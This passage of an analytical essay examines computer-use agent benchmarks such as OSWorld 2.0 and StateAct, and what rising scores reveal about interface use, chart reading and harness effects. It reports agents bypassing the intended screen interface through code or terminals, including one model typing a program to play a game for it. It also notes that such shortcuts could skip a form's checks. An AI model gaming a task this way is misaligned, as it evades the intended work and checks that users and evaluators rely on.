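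Steelman Labs is right that agents take shortcuts, but it claims they bypassed the interface in most tasks, while the benchmark's designers found this in about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The prediction that larger models would bring no progress has also held up poorly for completing tasks. It could still be right about clicking and dragging, because the scores don't show how often newer agents used the interface.

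The best evidence on how much agents need the interface comes from *StateAct*. In this harness, the main agent works through code and calls a second agent when a subgoal requires the screen. Only 28 of the 108 tasks required the screen. With Opus 4.8, the harness raised strict completion from 20.6% to 26.9% and the partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%, at about a ninth of the cost per task. Working around the interface can therefore be cheaper and more reliable, contrary to what Steelman Labs says about clicking.

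But when the researchers removed the second agent, the partial score fell to 45.9%, below Opus 4.8's score with screenshots alone. If the whole loss came from the 28 tasks that had used the screen, those tasks lost an average of about 60 points out of 100. Code can replace most of the clicking in this benchmark, but some tasks still depend heavily on using the screen.

Scores on short tasks are open to similar doubts. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in the first OSWorld need only a terminal, where users type commands, and that agents can largely script another 30%. Yutori's leaderboard has a separate category for models without the accessibility tree or a special channel for running code, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in it. Even in that category, a model could open a terminal on the screen instead of using each program as a person would. Simular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did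 something similar in the dinosaur game, typing a program into a terminal key by key to play the game for it.

Models have become much better at pointing to the right place in a still image. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this with screenshots, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test whether a model can hit a moving target like the advertisement in OSWorld 2.0.

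How much the shortcuts matter depends on the job. An employee who wants an expense claim paid may not care whether the agent clicked the button, as long as the shortcut didn't skip the form's checks. On a remote desktop, though, an agent may only be able to act through the screen. Simular has published all of Sai's trajectories on version 2.1, so other researchers could count how often it took shortcuts and check whether they caused errors.

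### Why a higher score doesn't reveal the cause

A rising score can show that a failure wasn't permanent, but not what caused it, because several faults can produce the same low score and developers usually change many things at once.

One of Simular's examples from OSWorld 2.0 illustrates the first difficulty. The agent has to compare a scanned vaccination record with a list of requirements and book the missing appointments. The third hepatitis B dose must come at least 16 weeks after the first and 8 weeks after the second. The record shows three doses, but the person needs a fourth because the third came 110 days after the first, two days too early, and only 40 days after the second.

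Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked hepatitis B as complete and scored 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly typed the name "Jeniffer" as "Jennifer" and scored 0. Sai got full marks by extracting the text with a program, storing the name for reuse, calculating the intervals between doses and checking the saved bookings at the end. Simular chose an example that favours its product, but the example still shows the problem. If the next version of Opus or Sol scored 1.0, the improvement could come from reading, memory, planning or checking, and only the trajectory would show which.

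Developers also work on all of these abilities together. GPT-6 Astra points more accurately and can keep searchable notes when its context fills up. OpenAI says the model is also better at asking about missing information and at following a task when the instructions change. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes research on training models to understand a company's rules, carry out long workflows and verify the results. If a model trained this way scores higher, we can't tell from its total score which part of the training helped.

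On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Better chart reading may therefore have contributed to Fable 5.2's higher score on OSWorld 2.1. But it doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 has a higher partial score on OSWorld 2.1 than GPT-6 Astra (83.5% compared with 79.5%), because GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on Chartography, well above Fable 5.1.

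The harness can also change at the same time as the model. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks on building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT.
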